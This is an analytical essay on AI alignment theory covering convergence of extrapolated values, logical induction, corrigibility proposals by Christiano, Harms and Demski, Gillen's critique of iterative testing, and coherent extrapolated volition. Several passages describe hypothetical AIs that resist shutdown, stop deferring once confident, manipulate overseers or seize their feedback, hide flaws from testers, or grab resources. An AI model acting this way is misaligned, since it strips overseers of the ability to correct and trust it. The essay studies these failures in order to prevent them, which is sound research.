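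A thought experiment in the comments on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* shows how an agent can have a precise definition of its goal and still be unable to predict what the goal condemns. Christiano had argued that an AI could know that his utility function condemns torture, provided that it could reason as well as people can. A commenter imagined replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would then begin with an exhaustive search for the data that match the fingerprint. The goal would be the same, and people could still predict that it condemns torture because they know where the fingerprint came from, but an AI with only the definition could not. One reply was that the AI could study people or ask them, but the commenter doubted that people could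 answer its questions without first formalising what "torture" means.

The agent's actions in the meantime matter a great deal. Commenters in the same discussion coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system that has the right goal but has not yet worked out what the goal implies. Until it does, it might gather resources without regard for the people in its way. One commenter feared that it might use up the universe computing the definition of its goal.

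### Answers that are eventually right

Suppose P ranks A above B for a million steps, then reverses the ranking and never changes it again. The limit ranks B above A, but an agent that had run half a million steps would have seen every step agree on the wrong ranking. This is quite possible in Skalse and Shovelain's example, since the emulated people could spend many rounds developing an argument in their notes before it changed the utility function they hand on.

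The commenter on *Updating Utility Functions* suggested that the agent might need something like a Cauchy criterion, a test for convergence that doesn't require knowing the limit. A sequence passes if, for any tolerance, all its terms from some point on lie within that tolerance of one another. The million-step sequence passes. Passing guarantees that such a point exists but gives no way to find it.

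Computability theory, the study of what computers can work out in principle, has a precise account of such processes. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski*, considered procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times. The last answer is always correct, but "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". Mark Gold published a similar analysis in the same year. In symbols, a function f is computable in the limit if there is a computable function g, the guess after s steps, such that

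f(x) = lim g(x, s) as s → ∞.

The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. But a simple procedure can answer it in the limit by guessing "no", running the program, and switching to "yes" if it stops. This procedure changes its answer at most once and always ends up right. While the guess is "no", however, the program might still stop at the next step. *On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) restates Joseph Shoenfield's theorem that the questions a procedure can answer in the limit are exactly those a computer could answer if it could also consult a device that solved the halting problem.

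A designer could build such a question into P without noticing. Suppose the emulated people rank A above B, keep searching for a counterexample to a certain principle with no time limit, and reverse the ranking if they find one. No single method can predict the outcome for every P of this kind, but an agent might still find the answer for a particular P, for instance by proving that no counterexample exists.

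These results also assume unlimited memory. If the emulations are deterministic and each round passes on at most a megabyte, P must eventually repeat an earlier state, after which it either stays in that state or cycles through several. The agent could in principle run P until that happened, but a megabyte has about 10^2,400,000 possible states, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

### Specker sequences and rate bounds

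In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed a sequence of numbers that a computer can generate, although no computer can calculate its limit to arbitrary accuracy. A simple version starts from 0.3333… and runs every possible program side by side, a few more steps at a time. Whenever the nth program stops, the nth digit changes from 3 to 4. The numbers never fall and never exceed 0.4444…, so they have a limit. But the digits of the limit show which programs eventually stop, so a computer that could print them all would solve the halting problem.

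If the utilities U_1(A), U_2(A) and so on follow this sequence, the agent can compute A's utility at every step but not in the limit. The agent does know from the start that the limit lies between 0.333 and 0.445, so this matters mainly for close decisions. If B has a constant utility of 0.4, for example, whether A is better depends on the first digit, which changes only if the first program stops. If that program stops, the agent will find out and can switch to A. If it runs forever, B is the right choice, but the agent may never be able to confirm that.

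Specker's sequence has no computable rate bound. A rate bound is a function N that gives, for any tolerance ε, a step N(ε) after which every approximation lies within ε of the limit. An agent that knew N could find the limit to within 0.01 by running the process for N(0.01) steps.

A rate bound also limits the harm from late reversals. Suppose somebody proves that U_n always lies within 10/n of U_∞. At step 67 the error on any outcome is below 0.15, so if A leads B by 0.3 then, the limit must also rank A above B. If A and B were nearly equal, P could still reverse their ranking for good at step 1,000,000, but the bound at that step is 0.00001, so an agent that acted on U_1,000,000 would have a regret of at most 0.00002. A guarantee of good behaviour therefore needs a rate bound as well as a limit, and the agent has to know the bound.

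A designer could force a rate bound by restricting how far each round may move the utility function: by at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The sequence would then converge at a known speed whatever the emulated people thought. But after ten rounds, no later discovery could change the utility of any outcome by more than 0.001, so the people could not correct a serious mistake they found in the eleventh round. A useful rate bound has to come from how the deliberation itself works, for example from a proof that each round is a contraction, and neither Christiano nor Skalse and Shovelain offer one.

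### Probabilities for facts not yet computed

Without a rate bound, the agent can still assign a probability to a claim such as "U_∞ ranks A above B" and choose accordingly. The definition of P already settles whether the claim is true, so the agent is uncertain only because it hasn't done the necessary reasoning.

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016) that the theory requires Y to be at least as probable as X if X implies Y. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then in formal logic 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. It would also already know every U_n that P generates. A finite agent needs rules for handling its uncertainty before it has done the calculation.

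Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. A slow process proves theorems one after another. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day, and once the proof arrived, each further share would bring a certain profit of 50 cents.

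Their algorithm meets this condition by simulating the traders. Each day it adds more trading strategies, combines them all into a single large trader, and sets prices that this trader cannot exploit. The price of every claim therefore converges. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high for a profit of at least 20 cents each time, without limit.

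A logical inductor can recognise patterns long before it can check them. Suppose P settles on B over A after a million steps. Each claim "U_n ranks B above A" is easy to write down but may take an enormous amount of computation to check. A logical inductor eventually learns to give the nth claim a probability close to 1 by day n, even if nobody could run P that far until much later. Where it finds no pattern, it relies on frequencies, for example by giving a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being a 7. An agent could use this to estimate how often late reversals happen among comparable pairs of options.

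The claim that the ranking will never change again is harder, because it covers infinitely many steps. If the claim is true but the background process can't prove it, a logical inductor never becomes certain of it, but does learn not to expect a reversal within any number of steps that a program can calculate in advance. An agent that believed the latest U_n would eventually be right about A and B, but it would have no measure of its own doubt, which it needs when deciding whether to do something irreversible.

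Logical induction doesn't supply the missing rate bound. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they appear. Replacing a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers would still leave a logical inductor. An agent's estimates of U_∞ can therefore be badly wrong for a long time, just as the sequence U_n can.

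The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. Even when an agent only needs to choose between A and B, the algorithm spreads its effort over every statement in its language. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Better estimates of U_∞ would not correct a mistake in P. If the emulated people came to favour themselves over the people outside, a good logical inductor would help the agent predict that preference and act on it.

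## Aiming at deference to people instead of at their values

An agent that maximises the limit of a process will defend that process even if its makers discover a mistake in it. Another approach is to build an agent that accepts and assists correction by the people responsible for it, so that nobody has to specify U* in advance. This disposition is called corrigibility, and the person or group whose corrections the agent is meant to accept is called the overseer.

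Most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction, because a corrected agent would stop pursuing them. Nayebi (2026) nevertheless calls corrigibility a promising alternative to encoding all of human morality, because people can still shut down or modify a corrigible system that goes wrong.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

Paul Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time, and closer to what its overseer wants. An agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of the overseer's preferences, it passes the distortion on, and its successors may add more. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It doesn't know exactly what those preferences are, but it knows the overseer would want a better approximation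 of them.

For example, suppose each new generation introduces an error of 0.1. If an agent starts with an error of 0.2 and copies its own preferences, its successors have errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the agent instead helps the overseer remove half of the existing error each time, the error stays at 0.2. An error of 0.4 would fall to 0.3, then 0.25, towards 0.2, and an error of 0 would rise towards 0.2. Nearby starting points therefore converge on the same error, provided that the agent and the overseer can keep finding half of the existing error.

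Christiano compares aiming at deference to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep corrects itself, instead of along a balance beam. He admits that this is simplified, because some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility. Designers therefore need a type of agent whose likely successors don't have those changes.

Christiano prefers an act-based agent, which considers the overseer's short-term preferences about what it does, including the preference that it be corrigible. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to at that moment. It doesn't need a good theory of human values to predict this, or to predict that people dislike being lied to. If the agent is considering a plan precisely because the plan would mislead the overseer, it should be easy to predict that the overseer would object. Eliezer Yudkowsky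 had suggested that this only seems easy to humans. Christiano replies that recognising whether somebody is being misled is objectively simpler than inventing the deception, and that agents will get better at such predictions as they become smarter.

He expects corrigibility to survive repeated amplification, in which designers combine agents into more powerful compound agents. The compound agent's values may drift, but it will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift is large enough to destroy its corrigibility. Suppose that happens when the error exceeds 0.5. In the example above, new errors of 0.1 never raise the total that far. A single round that added 0.45 would raise the error from 0.2 to 0.55, and correction would stop. Designers can therefore concentrate on preventing large failures instead of every slight deviation.

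Christiano excludes agents that defer only because they share the overseer's long-term goals. Suppose Alice's assistant wants her to live well and obeys her because she usually knows what that requires, but it values her health slightly more than she does. If she orders it to shut down while it is managing her diet, it may calculate that she would live better, by its own standard, if it stayed on. The small disagreement about values would then become a conflict over who is in control. Christiano thinks the same could happen with an agent that infers the overseer's values from evidence, if its conclusions differ slightly from those the overseer would reach on reflection.

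Christiano does not claim to know how to guarantee corrigibility. An agent that learns it from examples may fail in unfamiliar situations, and he suggests searching for such failures during training. Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't rely on a solution they can't write down and check for themselves, because a principle that works in a weak AI may have unforeseen results in a stronger one. In the discussion under Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely or had a training method they believed would ensure it.

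### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it has learned all it can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, raised this problem in response to work by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley on AI that tries to satisfy human preferences without knowing exactly what they are. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates it with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

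An agent's incentive to defer disappears as it becomes sure that an action is good. Suppose the action is worth 1 to the overseer with probability p and −1 otherwise. Acting without asking has an expected value of 2p − 1. Letting the overseer decide has an expected value of p if the overseer always decides correctly, because the agent gets 1 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. Deferring is therefore better by 1 − p, which approaches zero as p approaches 1.

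If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability q, deferring is worth only p − q, and the agent does better by acting alone when p exceeds 1 − q. For example, if the overseer is wrong 5% of the time, the agent stops deferring when it is more than 95% confident.

This does no harm if the agent's confidence is justified, since it then makes fewer mistakes than the overseer. But it may be confident because it has never considered the right answer. In an example from LessWrong's reference entry on corrigibility, an agent wants to maximise human happiness and considers only two theories of happiness, one favouring an opiate and the other a stimulant. If people resist the opiate, the agent learns from this and gives them the stimulant, but it still won't let its programmers turn it off. The programmers' real objection is to how the agent works out what happiness is, and its method of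 learning can't take that into account.

In the comments under Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Dearnaley, who defends a similar basin for value learning, disputes the objection. He argues that a good Bayesian can always change its mind. If people reacted in a way that had a one-in-a-billion chance under its current theory, it should look for a theory it had missed. He thinks demanding more than this means asking a rational agent to keep deferring to people it knows to be confused. Gillen replies that corrigibility is supposed to survive mistakes by the designers, and that a mechanism that stops working after enough updates doesn't provide it.

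Dearnaley is right that high confidence can be reversed, but it may take a lot of evidence. Suppose an agent gives odds of a billion to one that its utility function is right, and each of the overseer's protests is four times as likely if it is wrong. It would take 15 independent protests to bring the odds to about even. If the agent expects the overseer to protest either way, perhaps because it considers the overseer squeamish, no number of protests will change its mind. Bayes' rule also can't raise the probability of a theory the agent has never formulated, so the designers have to build in the search for new theories. Dearnaley expects that an agent too rigid to search for them would reason so poorly that people could outsmart it. But an agent that readily revises its theories of physics might still be rigid about the definition of its own goal.

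Christiano's act-based agent avoids this problem because it doesn't defer in order to gain information. No matter how certain the agent is about the overseer's long-term interests, the overseer still wants it to turn off when someone presses the button.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. In his overview, *0. CAST* (2024), he argues that training an AI to be corrigible as one of several desirable properties is probably a bad idea. An assistant that also aims to keep a person healthy has a reason to resist any correction that would make it worse at that, and the reason gets stronger as it finds more ways to help. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) apply the proposal to foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt for many uses. The model's overriding objective would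 be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it, and even self-preservation would matter only as a means to that end.

Harms expected an almost corrigible AI to help its developers make it more corrigible, since that would give them more control. This resembles Christiano's argument, but Harms's agent cares about the overseer's power instead of their approval of each action. It also has to avoid manipulating the overseer, who might otherwise approve a change that made the next version less corrigible.

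Harms tried to express the goal as a formula, and found in November 2025 that it would reward an AI for ruining the world. The formula compares how things turn out when a person's instructions come from one set of values with how they turn out when the instructions come from another set chosen at random. The person's power is how much better the first outcome is, judged by the first set of values. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want vegetables or ice cream, the right dinner is worth 1, and the wrong one is worth 0. An assistant that always follows her instructions scores 0.5, because the two sets of values differ half the time, and only then is the first dinner better, by 1.

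If the assistant knows what Alice really wants, it can raise its score to 1 by obeying her when her instructions don't match her wishes and serving her a poisonous dinner worth −1 when they do. Poisoning her lowers the value of the case that the formula subtracts, so the gap is 2 instead of 1 when the two sets of values differ. When they are the same, the two terms cancel, so the poisoning doesn't lower the score. People usually ask for what they want, so this assistant would usually poison Alice.

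Harms withdrew the formula. Removing the subtracted term would fix this fault, but an AI with unclear instructions might then gather power because it assumed most people would want it to. He still thinks corrigibility is a safer target than human values, because it is simpler and a near miss is more likely to be recoverable. But his formula was a near miss in writing down that goal, and it would have been catastrophic. Other researchers had read it without noticing the fault.

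Harms is also still working out what ideal corrigibility requires. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (2026), he asks what an agent should do if its overseer dies. He used to think it should write a note explaining the situation, finish its current orders and shut down. Now he thinks it should stop acting on the world but keep listening, because people could then correct it more easily if it had made a mistake. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), he writes that none of the past year's publications was a huge leap in understanding corrigibility. He thinks the clearest advance was perhaps Rubi Hudson's work on constructing goals that accept updates.

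### Which feedback should an agent trust?

Abram Demski offers a different target in *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025). He starts with endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a claim X if she expects that, on learning his probability for X, she would adopt it as her own. In symbols,

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle requires an agent to endorse its own future opinions in this way. Its present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. If it is equally likely to conclude tomorrow that X has a probability of 90% or 30%, it should give X a probability of 60% today. Demski notes that this is unrealistic for people, who forget things and get drunk. For example, people shouldn't defer to their opinion a year from now about what they had for lunch yesterday, because they will probably have forgotten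 by then.

Suppose, however, that an AI follows the principle completely and treats retrained versions of itself as its future self. If it expects Wednesday's training to teach it that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it already believes this on Tuesday and shuts down. If it expects to be ordered on Wednesday to shut down that day, it spends Tuesday preparing. This solves the problem of fully updated deference in a narrow sense, because the AI defers to what people will later conclude even if its current evidence would otherwise make it confident.

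The problem with deferring to people's advice is that the AI can influence it. Suppose the AI can either help its overseers honestly, which they will later rate at 0.8, or manipulate them into rating the manipulation at 1. If it endorses all its future opinions and expects to learn from these ratings, it already values manipulation at 1 and honest help at 0.8, so it manipulates them. It could get the same rating by seizing control of the feedback and rating itself.

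Demski's answer is selective endorsement, in which the AI adopts the opinions it expects to have later only to the extent that it would reach them legitimately. By legitimacy, he means whatever makes reasoning deserve trust. He thinks it may be as complicated as human values, and lists dozens of possible signs of it, such as valid logic, credible assumptions and the absence of an agenda. If such an AI considered manipulating its overseers, it would predict their approval but wouldn't count that approval as a reason to manipulate them. It would also have to expect most of its actual feedback to be legitimate, so people and the AI would need to work together to keep the feedback trustworthy. Demski argues that such an AI would not resist shutdown, and would neither avoid legitimate feedback nor seek it out.

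The AI will start with an imperfect idea of legitimacy, so Demski's proposal also needs a basin of attraction, in which approximately legitimate reasoning is good at becoming more legitimate. He acknowledges that errors that look small can be dangerous. An AI might recognise 99 of 100 ways of manipulating people as illegitimate and use the one it missed. He asks for a measure of approximation under which an approximately legitimate agent cannot go catastrophically wrong. Counting the forms of manipulation an AI recognises would not work, because the harm depends on which ones it misses. Demski doesn't supply the measure, and without it the claim that nearby starting points are safe has no definite meaning.

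### Stability in every direction

An agent can change in an enormous number of ways as it learns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2020 why corrigibility should be stable against all of them. If there are a million independent kinds of change and the agent corrects each with 99.9999% probability, the chance that it corrects them all is about 37%. If the probability for each is 99.999%, that chance is less than 1 in 20,000.

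Others replied that the changes aren't independent. There are infinitely many numbers that 1 + 1 doesn't equal, but one proof rules them all out. Similarly, a single disposition might make an agent reject every change that would make it less corrigible. Most people would refuse a pill that made them slightly more willing to commit murder, whatever chemicals it contained. A learning agent will also probably undergo only a small fraction of the possible changes.

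Byrnes accepted that a common cause could protect against many changes. If engineers had a perfect meter for corrigibility and corrected the agent whenever the reading fell, the number of possible changes wouldn't matter. But no such meter exists, so the agent has to notice the changes itself, and they may affect its ability or desire to do so. They are also harder to recognise than the effect of a pill that makes someone want to murder. Making a person slightly more curious sounds harmless, but it might eventually change their relationships, politics and moral views.

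Part of this disagreement comes from combining the claim that a fully corrigible agent stays corrigible with the claim that a partly corrigible agent becomes fully corrigible. The second claim requires that there be no flawed stable states nearby. For example, an agent might sincerely want to do what its overseer says but define "says" so narrowly that it ignores any request to revise the definition. This agent would be stable but would never become fully corrigible.

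In November 2025, Harms raised a related difficulty for his own proposal. A slightly imperfect agent may behave almost ideally but be built very differently from an ideal agent. If making it fully corrigible required a new architecture, its makers would have to build an almost entirely new mind, with no assurance that it would still be in the basin.

### Faults that testing does not reveal

Gillen challenges the assumption that the overseer and the agent can keep finding errors. Suppose a builder can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The tests will soon reveal leaks, drag and poor handling, and the builder can fix them. But most of the work is predicting how the ocean differs from the lake, including how hard the waves will hit and how much the bolts will rust. A builder who fixed only the problems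 that appeared on the lake would probably lose the ship.

For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run perhaps ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. New goals may then emerge from flaws that made no difference before. Gillen illustrates this with human psychology. A person may not notice a desire until they have the means to satisfy it. Someone else may behave well by imagining a mentor's reaction, but only when they think the mentor would know better. As they learn more, they do this less and eventually stop.

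Testing can also hide a fault. The easiest way to stop a model from misbehaving is to train it on examples of the misbehaviour. This stops the behaviour, but developers often can't tell whether they removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test.

If the error has a visible part of 0.3 and a hidden part of 0.2, and each revision halves the visible part but leaves the hidden part unchanged, the total error after ten revisions is just over 0.2. The tenth revision reduces the error by only about 0.0003, so the process seems to have converged. A corrigible agent would be willing to help with the hidden part, but Gillen thinks it would mostly be guessing about its future self, as the researchers are.

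The natural defence of the iterative approach is that every problem people fix improves the odds. Better tools for reading a model's internal workings and better theories of how training shapes behaviour would reveal more problems. Gillen agrees, but expects the benefit to level off quickly once the obvious faults are gone. Developers then have to decide whether to continue or to stop until they understand AI well enough to engineer corrigibility properly. Gillen considered several possible designs for an advanced AI, tried to list flaws in each that would pass every available test and cause trouble later, and concluded that the iterative approach was almost certain to fail.

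That conclusion is much stronger than the ship example supports. It rests on a personal estimate, and Gillen concedes that a search for hidden flaws may turn up many implausible ones. Gillen also notes the opposite risk, that people overlook flaws because they picture the design working as intended.

Commenters on Gillen's post suggested ways of finding the hidden faults. One proposed speeding up the changes that might expose them, much as engineers could soak the ship's joints in warm seawater to produce ten years of rust in a month, then test their strength. This would work for a ship because engineers know that rust is a threat and can measure it. AI developers would first have to know which changes to speed up, and Gillen thinks they lack the theory to identify them.

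Another commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice a problem as it emerged and report it while it was still mostly corrigible. Gillen agreed that this might happen with gradual changes, such as a growing sense that the overseer knows less than the AI does. Other changes may be too sudden. For example, someone who realises they don't endorse a habit usually realises it all at once. Another participant pointed out that people often take years to break the habit, and that many lose their religion in stages. If an AI's loss of corrigibility were similarly gradual, its overseers would have more time to catch it.

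Gillen considers whether developers could expose the AI to the new conditions gradually, testing it throughout. This would help only while the AI was unable or unwilling to hide what it had discovered about itself. An AI that does research better than people and knows they are testing it could easily behave as they hope. Reading its written reasoning might expose some problems, but not a desire it hasn't thought about yet.

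Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. On this view, developers only have to remove the hidden faults that would show up in situations the AI will actually face. But they need to know what those situations are, and an AI that does research and redesigns itself will keep changing them.

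Harms largely accepted Gillen's argument. After talking with Gillen, he wrote in November 2025 that the cycle of finding and fixing flaws would probably stop working long before an AI was robustly corrigible, unless researchers developed a much better theory of how minds work. He compared it to an engine that stops making a worrying noise although the fault remains. He still prefers corrigibility to other targets, but thinks it wiser not to build such an AI yet.

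### An overseer with mistaken values

Even a perfectly corrigible AI is only as good as the corrections it receives. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, compares consulting people about a superintelligent AI's decisions to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on whether to have dinner or go to the park first, he writes in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, but it has no idea what the move involves. An overseer in the dog's position could not keep halving the error, even if the AI accepted every correction.

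Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) raises a deeper problem, which is that the overseer may be wrong about their own values, if such error is possible. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or reward advisers who agree with them. They may also be reckless about new experiences or changes to their own minds that a powerful AI makes possible. The AI's corrigibility doesn't correct these errors, so the overseer and the AI form a combined agent with distorted values. For the pair to end up with the right values, the overseer's true values must also have a basin of attraction.

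But if human values have a broad basin of attraction, an AI that tries to learn them directly may also be able to improve an imperfect initial estimate. Corrigibility would then lose much of its claimed advantage. Dai concludes that he and others Christiano had persuaded should perhaps pay more attention to other approaches.

This doesn't quite follow. A corrigible AI relies on people being able to recover from human mistakes, while an AI that learns values directly might make mistakes no human would. A basin could be wide enough to include the first kind of mistake but not the second. Dai's argument does show that corrigibility alone can't guarantee convergence to U*.

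One reply in the discussion was that the basin is probably thin in some directions and thick in others, so a careful enough process will stay inside it. The process could examine and correct its own methods of reasoning, since those are easier to get right than particular moral questions. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He estimated that the equivalent of three full-time researchers were studying how to do philosophy well, or how people want their values to change, in relation to AI risk, and he called that estimate generous.

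Another reply was that bad values are catastrophic only if they become permanent. A corrigible AI leaves people free to change their minds, whereas an AI that acts on its best guess about their values might make that guess permanent. Dai answered that a corrigible AI could also make bad values permanent if its overseers had no interest in questioning them. With an AI that learned values directly, people could inspect what it had learned about how they want their values to change, and they might be alarmed enough to act.

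A further comment concerned whether people and a corrigible AI would end up in the same place each time. The AI shapes the society people grow up in, and those people then correct the AI. Over several generations, they might reach any of several stable outcomes by steps that everyone alive at the time considered reasonable. In one, people might have electrodes in their brains that keep them constantly happy. They would have no corrections to make, so the process would have reached a fixed point, even though that outcome would horrify most people today.

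## Whether there is a single ideal to converge on

If people and their AI could settle into any of several stable outcomes, it matters whether one of them is right. Skalse and Shovelain assume that their process of deliberation has a limit, but a different process might have a different limit, and so might the same process applied to a different person. An AI that serves only Alice needs every reasonable method of reflection to lead her to the same values. An AI that serves humanity also needs different people to reach the same values, or a way to act well when they don't.

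### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. In his first, simple example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knew this wouldn't just hand over box A, because in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. On harder questions, such as how to design an AI, Fred would need years of learning before he had a view, and by then he might be a very different person.

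Yudkowsky names three ways such an extrapolation can go badly. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred might become any of several kinds of person with different wishes. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

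Spread bears most directly on convergence, because the values of a person with high spread have several possible limits. Distance is a separate problem, since Fred's values might have a single limit that he could never recognise as his own.

The proposal doesn't require people to agree about everything. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article, describes an AI that acts only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. Where people's wishes diverge, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

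Yudkowsky also thinks the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop someone from destroying all of it. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he thinks the AI should stop or call its programmers instead of guessing. Before finishing the essay, he had begun to doubt that the rules about agreement belonged in the AI's initial design, since requiring wide agreement could block later improvements to those rules.

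Those improvements matter because the AI's first task is to work out what procedure people would prefer to the one its programmers gave it. The new procedure could then replace the old one. Yudkowsky leaves open whether all satisfactory starting procedures would lead to essentially the same final one or fall into different "self-consistent attractors". He also considers it quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory of morality for people to find. If there isn't one, he writes, people will have to reach the answer by making a decision.

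A commenter on the forum post *CEV* argued that the further one extrapolates people's wishes, the harder it becomes to make them cohere, and suggested combining the wishes first and extrapolating afterwards. The order can change the result. Suppose reflection pushes the weight a person gives to one of two values towards 0 if it starts below 0.5, and towards 1 if it starts above. Alice starts at 0.3 and Bob at 0.6. If each reflects alone, they end at 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5. If they average their weights first, they start at 0.45 and end at 0. Someone has to choose the order, and neither Alice's values nor Bob's determine which is correct.

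### Would fully rational people agree?

The philosopher Michael Smith argues for a single ideal in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, a person has a reason to do something in a given situation if they would want themselves to do it there, were they fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making their desires more coherent and unified. Smith then appeals to how people argue about reasons. If Alice thinks there is a reason to keep a certain promise and Bob thinks there isn't, they take themselves to be disagreeing, but they wouldn't be if each were only describing what their own fully rational self would want. Smith concludes that reasons of the kind people argue about exist only if all fully rational people would converge in their desires about what to do in each situation.

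This shows what would have to be true for moral argument to have a single subject, but not that it is true. Smith accepts that if fully rational people wouldn't converge, there are no moral facts of the kind people suppose. Part of his evidence that they would converge is that argument has eventually settled some bitter disputes, such as those over slavery. That is encouraging, but the people in those disputes shared a human psychology and influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence about agents unlike us, whose desires could be perfectly coherent and still be aimed at making paperclips.

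Other philosophers had tried to get a definite answer for one person at a time. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed full-information accounts of a person's good. On these accounts, what is good for Alice is roughly what she would want for herself, or want her actual self to want, if she knew all the relevant facts and appreciated them vividly. Three critics argued that full information doesn't determine a single set of preferences.

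David Velleman (1988) observed that the same fact can move a person differently depending on how they take it in. Alice might learn about an operation from a table of survival rates, a film of the surgery or a conversation with someone who had it, and all three could be accurate. Telling her to use the most vivid one doesn't settle which to use, because the film may be more vivid about the surgery and the conversation more vivid about the recovery. Showing her everything would still leave open what order to use and what to emphasize.

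To compare different lives fairly, Alice's idealised self would need to know what each is like from the inside. David Sobel (1994) questioned whether this is possible, because some lives are the way they are partly because the person living them doesn't know the alternatives. His example is a member of the Amish, a traditional Christian community that keeps apart from much of modern life. Someone who had already experienced a hundred other lives couldn't experience this one as a person raised in it would. Alice's idealised self might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it would then remember them from a perspective that none of those lives contained.

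Connie Rosati (1995) argued that a person always appreciates things through some particular personality. A cautious person and a reckless one can know the same facts about mountaineering but differ in what they can find attractive in it. If no single personality can appreciate everything, no single person can be fully informed in the required sense. Even if somebody constructed a being that could appreciate everything, it would be unclear why its preferences should count as Alice's.

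These arguments show that there may be many fully informed Alices, but not how much they would disagree. If they all wanted the actual Alice to have the operation and differed only about which hospital, her values would have no single limit but would still settle the important question of whether to have it.

### Choosing between idealisations

Carlsmith extends the criticism to any view that defines what a person should value as what some idealised version of them would value, a kind of view he had held himself. Idealisation is easy for an AI whose goal is written in a particular place in its code, since one can make the AI more knowledgeable, leave the goal alone, and see what it does. But such an AI hardly needs idealising, because anyone can read its goal directly. People's desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and idealisation is supposed to produce a coherent utility function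 from them. Nobody can test the procedure by checking that it preserves their utility function, because they don't have one yet.

Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Alice, an altruist, learns that it would convert her too. Her ideal self is an egoist grateful for the lesson if her idealisation includes reading the novel, and an altruist glad to have avoided brainwashing if it doesn't. In a more extreme case, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to build machines that bounce light around to compute something he can't understand, and it warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or it may have lost touch with everything he cares about.

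Alice can't determine which procedure to trust just by getting more information. Carlsmith's reason is that if facts alone can't settle which of two conflicting basic desires to favour, having all the facts won't settle it either. Specifying the procedure in more detail, for instance by requiring empathy or a calm mood, adds value judgments that somebody has to defend.

If Alice instead relies on her present opinions about how to reflect, those opinions may conflict or be mistaken. She might endorse a method of reflection, then reject it on learning that it would make her stop caring about her friends. It is also unclear why her opinions about methods should take priority over her love for her friends, when both are just attitudes she happens to have.

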